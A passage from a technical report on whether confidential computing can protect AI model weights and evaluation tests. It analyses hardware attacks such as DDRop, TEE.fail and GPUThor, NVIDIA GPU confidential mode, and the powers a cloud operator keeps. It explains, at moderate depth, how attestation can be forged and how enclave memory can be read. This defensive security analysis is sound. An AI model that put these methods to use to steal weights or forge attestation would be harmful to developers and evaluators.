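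The researchers used this to gain control over the memory of Intel's TDX. TDX encrypts the page tables of each confidential virtual machine and lets only its trusted module change them. The module first fills each new table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the memory still holds data that the attacker placed there earlier, which the processor decrypts and accepts as valid entries. An attacker who runs their own virtual machine on the server can use such a table to reach any address in physical memory, and this step worked every time the researchers tried it.

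The team used that access in two ways. First, it switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, as the firmware attacks on AMD's servers did. The victim's settings are encrypted under a different key, so anything the attacker writes over them decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of setting the debug bit. Once the bit is set, the hypervisor can copy the victim's memory and restore the original settings, and the victim's attestation still looks the same.

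The second use was to forge the launch measurement of a virtual machine that the attacker owns. This machine's settings are encrypted under its own key, so the attacker can overwrite them precisely instead of relying on chance to set the right bit. They replace the measurement of their own program with that of the approved one. When the program requests an attestation report, TDX returns a valid report with the wrong measurement.

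The forged measurement is the more serious result for a developer. The report has a valid signature and a new nonce, and it comes from the processor the developer agreed to rent, so checking it against a list of approved chips would not reveal the forgery.

By default, TDX relies on the ownership mark. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds an authentication code to the data in memory. This prevents an attacker from corrupting another customer's virtual machine and so blocks the debug attack. But the attacker can still forge the measurement of their own machine, because old data written under that machine's key still has a valid code. On AMD's servers, DDRop can make virtual machines use outdated data, but the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX.

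The researchers came from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they have published the board designs, controller firmware and attack code. Others can therefore reproduce the device without repeating the research.

| Attack | Published | Equipment cost | Memory | Physical access | Main result |
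|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | One-time access to a memory module | Broke SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 | Brief access to fit an active interposer | Extracted protected data; affected SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Access to fit a passive interposer and recording equipment | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
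| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Access to fit a passive interposer and recording equipment | Extracted a key that can forge TDX and SGX reports; extracted OpenSSL keys on AMD |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Brief access to fit an active interposer | Read TDX memory and forged a TDX measurement |

### How one stolen key endangers other machines

DDRop threatens the server it is attached to. A key stolen with WireTap or TEE.fail can also harm people who never used the compromised server, because many verifiers accept reports from any genuine Intel processor. The attacker can buy a server and install the interposer at home, so guards at the developer's chosen data centre do not make the theft harder.

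To steal weights with a forged report, an outsider would still have to obtain the encrypted file and divert the developer's connection, two obstacles the cloud operator does not face. According to SC Media, the connection can be diverted without the client noticing.

Some systems put the same secret on many machines, which creates a similar problem. Secret Network keeps a master key in an enclave on every computer that validates its transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the entire network. They did not need an attestation key or any forgery. An evaluation that runs on many servers should therefore use separate keys where possible, but an attacker could still steal a complete copy of the weights from any server that loads them in full.

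Blockchain networks are more exposed than AI evaluations, because many let any computer with a valid report join, wherever it is. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began introducing lists of approved processors or checks that a machine is in a known cloud. Such a list does not stop the operator of an approved server from extracting that server's key.

### What the vendors fixed and what they excluded

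BadRAM is the only one of the five attacks that AMD is known to have fixed in firmware. After Battering RAM bypassed the fix, AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because the attack was "outside the scope of the published threat model". AMD and Intel took the same position on TEE.fail.

AMD's decision to fix BadRAM fits this rule poorly, because that attack also started with someone altering the hardware. Whether a vendor fixes a flaw seems to depend on the difficulty of the repair as well as the type of attacker. Firmware can search for memory aliases at start-up, but Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* likewise concludes that ending deterministic encryption requires new hardware.

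New hardware could solve the problem with reasonable drawbacks, though it doesn't help a developer who has to rent a server today. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes a design that prevents replay and was about 10 per cent slower in the paper's experiments than the encryption in today's server enclaves. Vendors could also build memory into the same package as the processor, leaving no exposed connection for an interposer, but this would limit how much memory a server could have and make it harder to upgrade.

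Vendors argue that they never promised enclaves would withstand such attacks. The clearest statement of this view is in a 2026 primer on AMD's SEV-SNP. According to the primer, one company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, and the threat model assumes that company can be trusted as the physical host but not as the hypervisor's operator. On this reading, TEE.fail and Battering RAM confirm that vendors were right to exclude physical attacks. The enclave still protects customers from a rogue administrator working remotely and from another customer who breaks into the hypervisor.

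According to the primer, customers do not have to trust data-centre technicians who handle hardware that is not running. This protection is useful, but its boundary is hard to maintain in practice. Servers normally have to be off when someone changes a memory module, so a technician would fit an interposer then. The attack then runs entirely in software, controlled by a hypervisor that customers also do not have to trust.

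DDRop replies that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. Vendors' marketing partly supports this. Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads", and a customer could not tell from that phrase that the protection depends on who can open the server.

The two sides disagree less about what customers should do. TEE.fail advises enclave users to make sure they trust their cloud provider, which the vendors' threat models also require. A developer can rely on an enclave to limit what the operator's ordinary software and remote staff can do, but should not place weights with an operator it suspects might open the server to steal them.

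### Who could get to the server

An outside hacker is the least likely person to carry out one of these attacks on a server in a large data centre, because they would have to take over the host's software and also get into a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* reasonably argues that tightly guarded sites are harder to attack in this way.

Data-centre staff are better placed, because a technician who replaces faulty memory has a normal reason to open a server and DDRop needs only one short visit. The technician may not control the hypervisor, though, so at a well-run cloud the attack could require two people with different jobs to work together. If the operator itself is the attacker, it can order both people to take part.

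Someone in the supply chain could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or delivery, before they reach the data centre and its guards. The attacker would also need control of the host's software later, and would have to either know which servers will run the evaluation or tamper with many modules. A developer can make this harder by choosing servers at short notice from a large pool, although that conflicts with approving and inspecting particular machines in advance.

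A state could combine these routes by recruiting an employee, intercepting a delivery or ordering an operator to provide access. Such an order would overcome both the locked door and the hypervisor. The price of the equipment is irrelevant to an attacker with those powers, but it matters that hobbyists can now afford it, because anyone with a genuine server can practise the attack or extract that server's keys.

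Inspection would catch some of these attacks. A person who opens the server could find an interposer, and TEE.fail's recording equipment would be hard to hide. BadRAM leaves no visible sign because it changes only the data on a module's own chip, but the start-up search should detect the alias. For valuable weights, the developer could have someone it trusts check the memory, seal the server and watch it until the evaluation ends. The operator would have to agree, and most public cloud customers never see the machines they rent.

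Whose secrets are at risk depends on who houses the server. If the developer houses it, as in the Gemini pilot, the weights stay in the developer's building, but the evaluator has to trust the developer not to attach a device and read the tests. If an independent cloud company houses it, the company's staff could physically reach both the weights and the tests.

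## What NVIDIA's confidential computing protects when weights are on a GPU

The physical attacks described so far target a server's main processor and its memory modules. Most of a large model's computation happens on GPUs, whose memory holds the unencrypted weights while the model runs. Anyone who can read that memory can get the weights without the decryption key.

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and has kept it in Blackwell and Rubin. The mode blocks the host's software from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts the traffic between the GPU and the processor. It does not encrypt the H100's memory, and it depends on the processor enclave that drives the GPU.

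### The route of the weights onto the card

In the running example, the evaluation program decrypts the weights in the confidential virtual machine's private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, because the processor's enclave treats attached devices as untrusted. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, therefore encrypts the weights again with a new key and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the connection between a processor and its devices, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

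The computation then runs on the unencrypted weights. Gu and colleagues explain that once one of the GPU's compute units has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks that unit from all memory outside the region. A program on the GPU therefore cannot write the weights directly into the staging buffer. Separate circuits called copy engines encrypt the results while moving them out, and the driver decrypts them inside the virtual machine.

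This traffic has stronger encryption than a server's main memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a method, AES-GCM, that uses a new number for every message. In simplified form, the ciphertext is

*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, *n*)

where *P* is the message, *K* the key, *n* the message's number and *S* a stream of random-looking bits computed from the key and the number. As in the original SGX, the changing number hides repetition, so a device on the PCIe connection cannot match repeated values as TEE.fail did on the memory bus. Both ends count the messages, so they reject an old one that an attacker sends again, and an authentication code reveals any alteration. Researchers had previously reconstructed neural networks by recording unencrypted traffic on memory and PCIe buses. Encryption makes this much harder.

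The method fails if two messages share the same key and number, because combining their ciphertexts cancels out *S* and leaves *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂. The software therefore has to replace the key before the numbers run out. According to NVIDIA (2025), replacing keys during a session did not yet work on Blackwell GPUs or on Hopper servers that combine eight GPUs. If such a Hopper server runs out of numbers, transfers fail and the application crashes, but no data is exposed. Heavy use of one key may also make it slightly easier to break. Restarting the virtual machine creates new keys, so the parties to an evaluation could restart it between test runs.

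NVIDIA calls Blackwell the first GPU able to join a processor's enclave directly, with hardware that encrypts the PCIe connection and makes the staging buffer unnecessary. However, Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux added initial support for the new method in February 2026.

### Encrypted memory or controlled access

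On the H100, only access control protects the weights in memory. A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected region, but the data there is unencrypted, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also notes. In a server's main memory this would be a serious gap, because an attacker can fit an interposer into a memory slot. The H100 has no such slot, because its memory chips sit in the same package as the processor and connect to it through dense wiring. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package and probing those wires technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model.

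How Blackwell GPUs protect their memory depends on the product. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 describe encrypted traffic between the RTX PRO 6000 and its memory chips, which are outside the processor's package and so easier to reach. The notes make no such statement about the B200, the larger GPU for AI data centres. *Confidential LLM Inference* says the closely related B100 encrypts its memory, but no cloud provider offered that GPU in confidential mode at the time of its tests. A developer should assume that a B200 protects its memory with access control rather than encryption unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

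NVIDIA's claims about Rubin are broader, but they also leave unclear whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, protects GPU memory, which could mean either encryption or access control. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the rack encrypts data on every bus, which covers data moving between chips but not necessarily data stored in a GPU's memory.

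| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Access control only | Access control; encryption unconfirmed | NVIDIA claims protection; encryption unconfirmed |
| Connection to the processor | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers; direct hardware encryption where the whole system supports it | Encrypted |
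| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | Encrypted, for up to 72 GPUs |
| Firmware | Closed; NVIDIA's signature required | Closed; NVIDIA's signature required | Details unconfirmed |
| Performance counters | Off, except in developer mode | Off, except in developer mode | Unconfirmed |
| Timing and traffic volume | Partly visible to the host | Probably visible, given the same staging buffers | Unconfirmed |

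Memory encryption would mainly help against someone who probes the memory chips. It would do little against a flaw in the GPU's access checks, because the hardware would decrypt data for an attacker who got past those checks just as it does for permitted requests. The attacks that switched on AMD's debug mode worked this way.

Performance counters measure how heavily a program uses different parts of the GPU, which can reveal what the program is doing. NVIDIA switches them off in the full confidential mode but leaves them on in a developer mode meant for tuning software. In the full mode, the driver won't run work on the GPU until someone marks it as ready, normally after attestation. In developer mode, the GPU is already marked as ready, so a program could load weights onto it without any check. Attestation detects developer mode and fails, so this risk applies to customers who skip it.

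### Firmware and the GPU's root of trust

Several small security processors on an H100 have to start in a fixed order, each checking the next one's firmware, before the card can sign an attestation report with the key derived from its fused secret. Gu and colleagues took this order from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post.

On some boards, the firmware checks begin outside the GPU, in a controller made by another company, Microchip. The controller checks the firmware of the GPU's foundation security processor, which also checks itself using code fixed in the chip. The foundation processor then verifies the firmware of the GPU system processor, which manages the card and agrees on encryption keys with the driver. A processor called SEC2 sets up the protected memory region and erases data that programs no longer need.

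Outside reviewers have little information to work with, and public accounts disagree even about which processor produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk attributed the task to the foundation processor, while the company's patents attribute it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues point out that the discrepancy doesn't affect security, since customers have to trust both processors.

Some of the GPU's firmware ships with the driver, which loads it onto the GPU each time the system starts. The developer's choice of driver version therefore also determines which firmware manages the GPU. The GPU accepts only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature, so neither the developer nor the cloud operator can substitute their own.

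NVIDIA's attestation reports improve on AMD's by including hashes of the firmware, so firmware modified for one customer should produce a different hash. But NVIDIA also supplies the reference values that the hashes are checked against, so it could sign a modified version and supply a matching value.

### Why the GPU needs the processor enclave

A GPU needs a confidential virtual machine to provide confidential computing. That virtual machine must run on an Intel or AMD processor, or on NVIDIA's own processor in a Rubin rack. The virtual machine runs the driver and has full authority to configure the GPU. On an H100, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret when the system starts and derive 44 keys from it. The virtual machine holds a copy of these keys, which protect the weights, commands and results in transit.

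Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the GPU. An attacker who used Staleus or DDRop to read the machine's memory could take the weights before they reached the GPU. If the program had already erased its copy, the attacker could look there for the shared secret and use it to decrypt recorded PCIe traffic. An attacker who could also run code in the virtual machine could make the GPU copy the weights back.

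A genuine GPU report also does not prove that the GPU is attached to a genuine enclave. TEE.fail showed this by pairing a genuine GPU report with a forged Intel TDX report. The verifier has to check both devices and the link between them.

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about physical attacks for the same reason. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices on the PCIe and main memory buses as a goal. They also explain that the processor vendor provides the security for data in main memory, and both Intel and AMD exclude attacks on the memory bus. NVIDIA can meet the goal on the PCIe connection, which it encrypts itself, but not in memory modules that another company's processor controls. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the dangers that the system does not address.

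### What outsiders could check in a closed design

NVIDIA has published the source code for part of its driver, but most of the confidential mode is in closed firmware and software. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University studied it from outside. They modified the open parts of the driver to record what passed through them, and searched the staging buffers for anything the host could read. Their tests used one H100 at a time, on a server with AMD's SEV-SNP.

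The firewall blocked nearly all of the reads the researchers tried. They tested about 4.2 million locations in the address range through which the host controls the GPU. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent returned non-zero values, compared with only 1,042 locations, or about 0.02 per cent, with it on. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the ones still readable were harmless. They asked the company to explain why those registers need to stay open.

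The driver's management commands were less well hidden. The driver encrypts their contents but leaves metadata readable, such as sequence numbers and each queue's current position. A malicious host can therefore follow the pattern of commands. It can also change the queue positions, which the researchers think might cause the GPU to skip, repeat or reorder commands. They did not turn this into an attack that steals data.

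They also found that timing can reveal the size of some transfers. They recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's system processor over the life of a virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. These timings don't directly reveal the values of weights. The volume and timing of the main data traffic could be more useful to someone trying to learn about the evaluator's tests, for example by estimating the length of questions and answers.

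Another weakness is that the host could forge the GPU's signal that it has finished erasing memory, which might make the driver treat the memory as empty too early. The driver signs its erase commands, so the host cannot alter them without detection, but the GPU's signal has no such protection. The security processor also wipes memory when the GPU resets, before the host can see it, which limits what an attacker could gain.

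Weights reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running general programs on its GPUs. This path matters most for weights, but the researchers could see less of it than of any other because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed. By intercepting calls to an encryption library, they saw CUDA collect the right kinds of keys. They call the rest of their account of how CUDA protects weights "reasoned speculation". They found no leak on this path, but they rated both its confidentiality and its integrity as unknown.

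Gu and colleagues said in a conference talk that the mode secures bulk data, but not always the context around it. None of the leaks exposed a weight or a key, which is fairly good news for a developer worried about theft of the weights. But this finding comes from one team's partial view, and researchers have had far less time to study the GPU's security processors than Intel's and AMD's designs.

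### Rowhammer and GPUThor

Access control does not prevent one part of memory from physically disturbing another. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory, which sits on separate chips around the GPU. The attack made AI models less accurate by corrupting their weights.

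Later attacks corrupted the tables that control which memory a program can reach. In spring 2026, two teams used this method to take over the host computer from a GPU. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), their attacks required the IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits a device's access to main memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that took over the host even with the IOMMU on.

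NVIDIA had advised customers to switch on error correction, which repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two. Three flips in one block can escape detection, but earlier GPU attacks caused too few flips for this to matter. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused 500 to 23,500 times as many. Memory chips try to identify rows under attack and refresh their neighbours, so attackers also access decoy rows to divert this defence. Earlier attacks accessed the decoys about as often as the rows that did the damage. *GPUThor* showed how to access the damaging rows more often than the decoys without triggering the defence.

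With error correction off, the team produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With it on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each error stopped the card until someone reset it. They also gained full control of the host in less than two minutes, after about four days of preparation to find suitable bits. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026.

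The researchers have not shown GPUThor working on any data-centre GPU in confidential mode. All four vulnerable cards belong to the Ampere generation, which came before Hopper and has no confidential mode. The researchers found no bit flips on several data-centre cards, including the A10, A30, L4 and L40, and did not test a Hopper or Blackwell GPU.

The cards without bit flips have not been shown to be immune. Lin and colleagues say these cards may have different defences that a more sophisticated attack could overcome. Newer GPU memory includes extra error correction on the chip, but researchers have caused bit flips in DDR5 memory that has a similar feature.

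An attacker would also have to run a program on the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns each GPU to one virtual machine, which keeps other cloud customers off it. In an AI evaluation, though, the program could be the evaluator's interpretability code. If someone extended GPUThor to a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, that code might be able to corrupt the scores or attack the driver, which holds the keys. *GPUBreach* calls for vendors to reconsider how much their drivers trust the GPU.

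### When a model needs many GPUs

Each H100 in Gu and colleagues' server had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with several hundred gigabytes of weights has to span several GPUs. The GPUs exchange intermediate results many times for each piece of text, using switches and fast connections called NVLink. These connections carry information about both the model and the tests.

On Hopper, NVIDIA supports confidential computing across multiple GPUs with a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU but, to improve performance, leaves traffic among the GPUs unencrypted. Gu and colleagues warn that someone able to intercept the NVLink connections or the switches might observe or alter the data. They did not test this because their server could not run the mode. The connections are inside the server,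 where the host's ordinary software cannot reach them, but a developer who distrusts the operator's hardware staff would need to guard them too.

Attestation also takes more work in Protected PCIe mode, because the developer's verifier has to check the virtual machine, eight GPUs and four switches, and the switches run their own firmware. Missing one device could be enough to expose data, because all of them take part in the same computation. The GPUs normally run the same firmware, so an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit any of them.

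More devices also mean more false alarms. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and keep working. This repair changes the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA warned that certain older drivers did not recognise the new values, so attestation failed on healthy GPUs. A later driver fixed this. A customer who sees such a failure needs NVIDIA's help to distinguish a repair from tampering, and may be tempted to ignore the failure if it is holding up a large evaluation.

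Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, but software support lagged behind here as well. NVIDIA's August 2025 release allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine, so customers who needed several GPUs had to use Hopper, with unencrypted links. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists support for up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted links. NVIDIA's own tests on B300s, using a model with 397 billion parameters, measured a 1 to 7.5 per cent loss in output. With losses this small, speed is no longer a good reason to leave the links unencrypted.

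A model too large for eight GPUs has to run across several servers, each with its own virtual machine and set of reports. The confidential mode in the August 2025 release did not work with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a GPU exchange data directly with a network card. Traffic between servers therefore has to pass through the virtual machines, whose software must encrypt it before it reaches the network. This gives the parties more code to review and more keys to manage.

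The Rubin rack should remove much of this work by treating 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them as one protected domain. Currently, a failure at either NVIDIA or the processor vendor can expose the weights. NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the processors in the Rubin rack, so customers would no longer have to trust Intel or AMD as well. But NVIDIA alone would vouch for the whole machine, and outside researchers have had little time to examine its processor enclave.

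### Leaks through software and answers

The confidential mode protects a program from its host, but not from flaws in the program itself. NVIDIA says it does not protect against vulnerable code that runs the model inside the virtual machine, or against an application that logs the data it handles. Lin and colleagues note that other researchers have exploited memory bugs in CUDA programs to take control of the programs and tamper with AI models. Such a bug could let an attacker use a specially written input to take over the evaluation program after it has passed attestation. Because the program has access to the unencrypted weights, the attacker could then send them out through any connection the parties had allowed.

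The mode also cannot limit what people learn from the model's answers. Someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate the original without attacking the hardware or seeing the weights. Answers to a few thousand test questions would provide little training data. An evaluator who receives gradients or the model's internal values learns much more from each question and could work out parts of the model. The developer therefore has to limit how many queries the program accepts and how much detail it returns.

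## What the cloud operator can still do

Even with confidential mode on, the cloud operator owns, starts and updates the server that holds the GPU and its processor, and can switch it off. Supporters of enclaves argue that these powers do not endanger the weights, because the operator would need the chip maker's help to steal them. The strength of this argument depends on the operator, since some cloud companies design the enclave hardware themselves and some also develop the model under test.

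### The powers an enclave leaves in place

The operator has physical custody of the server, which attacks such as DDRop and TEE.fail require. It installs the motherboard firmware, which Mior altered. It also runs the hypervisor, which schedules the virtual machine and can interrupt it for side-channel measurements.

The operator also chooses the machine. A customer usually asks for a type of server, and the operator's control plane (the systems that create and manage virtual machines) picks one from the pool. An operator that had fitted an interposer to a single server could send the evaluation there without affecting any other customer. Gloria Z argues that a well-designed service should prevent this kind of targeting, for example by relaying requests so that whoever routes them cannot tell who sent them. Relays can hide one person among a chatbot's many users, but they do little for an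 evaluation because the operator knows which account rented the servers.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, someone with access to the control plane can typically shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services. A duplicate of the evaluation program has the same measurement as the original, so the operator could let the original run normally, start the copy on a server prepared for an attack, and request the key again. The developer's key management system would receive a valid report from approved software. To prevent this attack, the system has to limit how many times it releases the key, and someone has to investigate any extra requests.

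The operator can also exploit a bug that the developer has already fixed. If the developer replaces a faulty evaluation program but the key management system still accepts the old version's measurement, the operator can start the old version again and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key management system offline except when the enclave needs to decrypt the weights.

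The operator also decides when to install firmware updates. The developer can reject an outdated server but cannot make the operator update it. If every server in the pool is outdated, the parties have to wait for an update or accept a known flaw, and an evaluator with only a few days of access may not be able to wait.

The encrypted weights stay in the operator's storage, and deleting the file through a customer account does not prove that the operator kept no copy. The operator can also record who connects to the enclave, when they connect and how much data they exchange. Encryption hides none of this, and lookups of server names may travel unencrypted. Such records could reveal that a government agency is testing a particular model before anyone has announced it. Reply sizes might show roughly how often the model refused to answer, since refusals tend to be short.

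An operator whose attack has failed could fake a hardware fault to get another try. Switching off the server does not expose the weights directly, but each restart involves a new choice of server, a new start-up and another release of the key. Operators can also interrupt a test openly. The standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer agreement, updated in June 2026, lets AWS suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk. A test of a model's hacking ability could easily look like one. AWS can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice.

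### Whether theft requires two companies to collude

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues for trusting enclaves despite these powers. It acknowledges that enclaves still require some trust, but claims that a cloud operator and a hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. The operator has the server but not the secrets inside the chip, while the manufacturer can certify keys but does not hold the customer's data. A customer who believes that the two companies have too little to gain from colluding can therefore trust the enclave.

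A simple model shows what this claim assumes. Let *p* be the chance that the operator tries to steal the weights, *c* the chance that the chip maker would help, and *f* the chance that the operator has an attack that works without help. The chance of theft is then

*p* × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *c*]

If the chip maker is very unlikely to help, *c* is close to zero and the result is roughly *p* × *f*. The weights are safe from an operator that wants to steal them only if *f* is also close to zero.

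Past attacks suggest that it often is not. Staleus and Skyfall require only control of the hypervisor, and an operator can also supply the firmware and device that Mior requires. Such attacks work until the vendor issues a fix and the operator installs it, so an operator that found the flaws first could have used them without AMD's help. On Intel's TDX machines, *f* is higher still if the operator is willing to open its servers, because DDRop lets an attacker forge a measurement there.

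Keeping the memory encryption key inside the chip does not stop every physical attack, since the TEE.fail team recovered signing keys without obtaining it. Trask and colleagues argue that an operator who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, because the encryption keys stay inside the chip. This is true of an operator who only copies the encrypted contents.

To defeat the enclave, the operator needs the chip maker's help, a leaked key or an unfixed flaw, so "collude" is also too narrow a word. An operator with a stolen attestation key can forge reports whether or not the chip maker knows about the theft, and Trask and colleagues accept that leaked chip secrets break the root of trust. The enclave is still a real improvement on an ordinary server, because an administrator has to mount a deliberate attack, which takes expertise and would be hard to pass off as maintenance.

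### When the operator designs the enclave

The no-collusion claim requires two separate companies, but AWS both designs and operates its Nitro system. AWS launched Nitro in 2017 and uses it for all its modern rented servers. It consists of cards that handle storage, networking and management separately from the main processor, a security chip that protects the server's firmware, and a small hypervisor. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype they built on Nitro for AI evaluations and acknowledge that its users have to trust AWS as the hardware vendor.

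Nitro's main defence against AWS's own staff is to give them no means of access. AWS says nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory. Staff maintain the servers through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The claim is more believable because this design makes rare faults harder to diagnose. Engineers cannot always examine them on the live server and may have to reproduce them with the customer on separate hardware.

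AWS also sells Nitro Enclaves, which produce attestation reports. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* describes them as an extra layer that isolates data from the customer's own operators and software. They could help hide an evaluator's tests from the developer's staff, but they do not add an outside party to check on AWS. Even the random numbers an enclave uses to make its keys can come from AWS hardware. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) recommends mixing in randomness from an external source, but gives AWS's own key management service as the common example.

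Nitro Enclaves are also too slow for large models. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues had no GPU and ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A developer with a frontier model would have to use AWS's ordinary virtual machines with AI accelerators. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) says that the ban on operator access also covers these machines, and that AWS introduced attestation for its ordinary virtual machines in 2025.

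The main outside check on Nitro is a design review that AWS commissioned from NCC Group, a British security company. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, found that the design supported all seven claims they examined, including that no employee can log in to a server, no administrative command can reach customer content, and no employee can put code directly on a server. The design also forbids giving one customer's machine its own version of the software, which should reassure developers who fear being singled out.

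But the review covered only the administrative commands, the staff who use them, and the way AWS develops and deploys Nitro's software. It left out the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and physical security. The reviewers interviewed AWS engineers and read AWS documents, but did no hands-on testing, and they could not confirm that the finished system matched the design. They gave no assurance about later changes, whether AWS made them by choice or under compulsion. Their findings are decent evidence that a single employee had no easy way in at the time. They are much weaker evidence of what AWS could do as a company, because AWS writes and signs the software that enforces the restrictions.

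AWS has since produced a mathematical proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof shows no sequence of the operations it covers can read or alter a virtual machine's private data without authorisation. According to Wilson, the proof is 330,000 lines long and AWS checked it by machine.

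This is stronger evidence than testing, and it covers some of the code NCC Group did not review. So far it applies only to the main operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It also assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, so it would not rule out a transient-execution leak in the processor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, but customers would still have to rely on AWS to confirm that a particular server runs the version it proved correct.

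Wilson's talk lists four items as "independent validation" of AWS's claims: the NCC Group review, two AWS white papers and AWS's service terms. Only the review comes from outside AWS. A developer who wants another company to vouch for the processor can choose an AWS server that supports AMD's SEV-SNP.

### When the operator is also the developer

In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud operator, so the weights stayed within the company and the secret at risk was the evaluator's tests. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the independent part of the protection came from the chipmakers, Intel and NVIDIA.

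Trask and colleagues say that whoever launches the enclave gains only one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. That is true when the developer and the evaluator are both ordinary customers of the cloud. A developer that owns the cloud also has an operator's other powers. The evaluator could ask to use another company's cloud, but the developer would then have to send its weights there.

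The roles could merge further if developers use their own chips. Gloria Z notes that Google has mentioned enclave support for TPUs, the AI processors it designs. If Google ran an evaluation on TPUs, the maker of the server's main processor might be the only outside company vouching for the hardware. No outside company would be vouching for it if Google had designed that processor too.

| Arrangement | Roles that merge | Independent check that remains | Secrets most exposed |
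|---|---|---|---|
| The operator uses another company's chips | None, unless the operator also verifies attestation | The chip maker's signature | The weights and the tests, if the operator has an unfixed flaw or a stolen key |
| The operator designed the enclave, as with AWS Nitro | Operator, enclave designer and signer of reports | NCC Group's 2023 review; inspection of the code and proofs once AWS allows it | The weights and the tests, if AWS itself misbehaves |
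| The operator is the developer, as Google can be | Operator and developer, and sometimes the verifier | The chip makers' signatures, if the evaluator can check them | The tests |

### Reputation, contracts and a bribed employee

A large cloud company has good reasons not to attack a customer. If customers learned that it had stolen a developer's weights, many would leave, and it would have gained only one model. Redford and Kuan similarly argue that letting employees see customer data would go against AWS's commercial interests. The argument is weaker for AI weights than for most data, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models and may compete with the customer. It also depends on customers finding out, and some attacks on enclaves let the attacker restore the original settings afterwards, so the victim might never notice.

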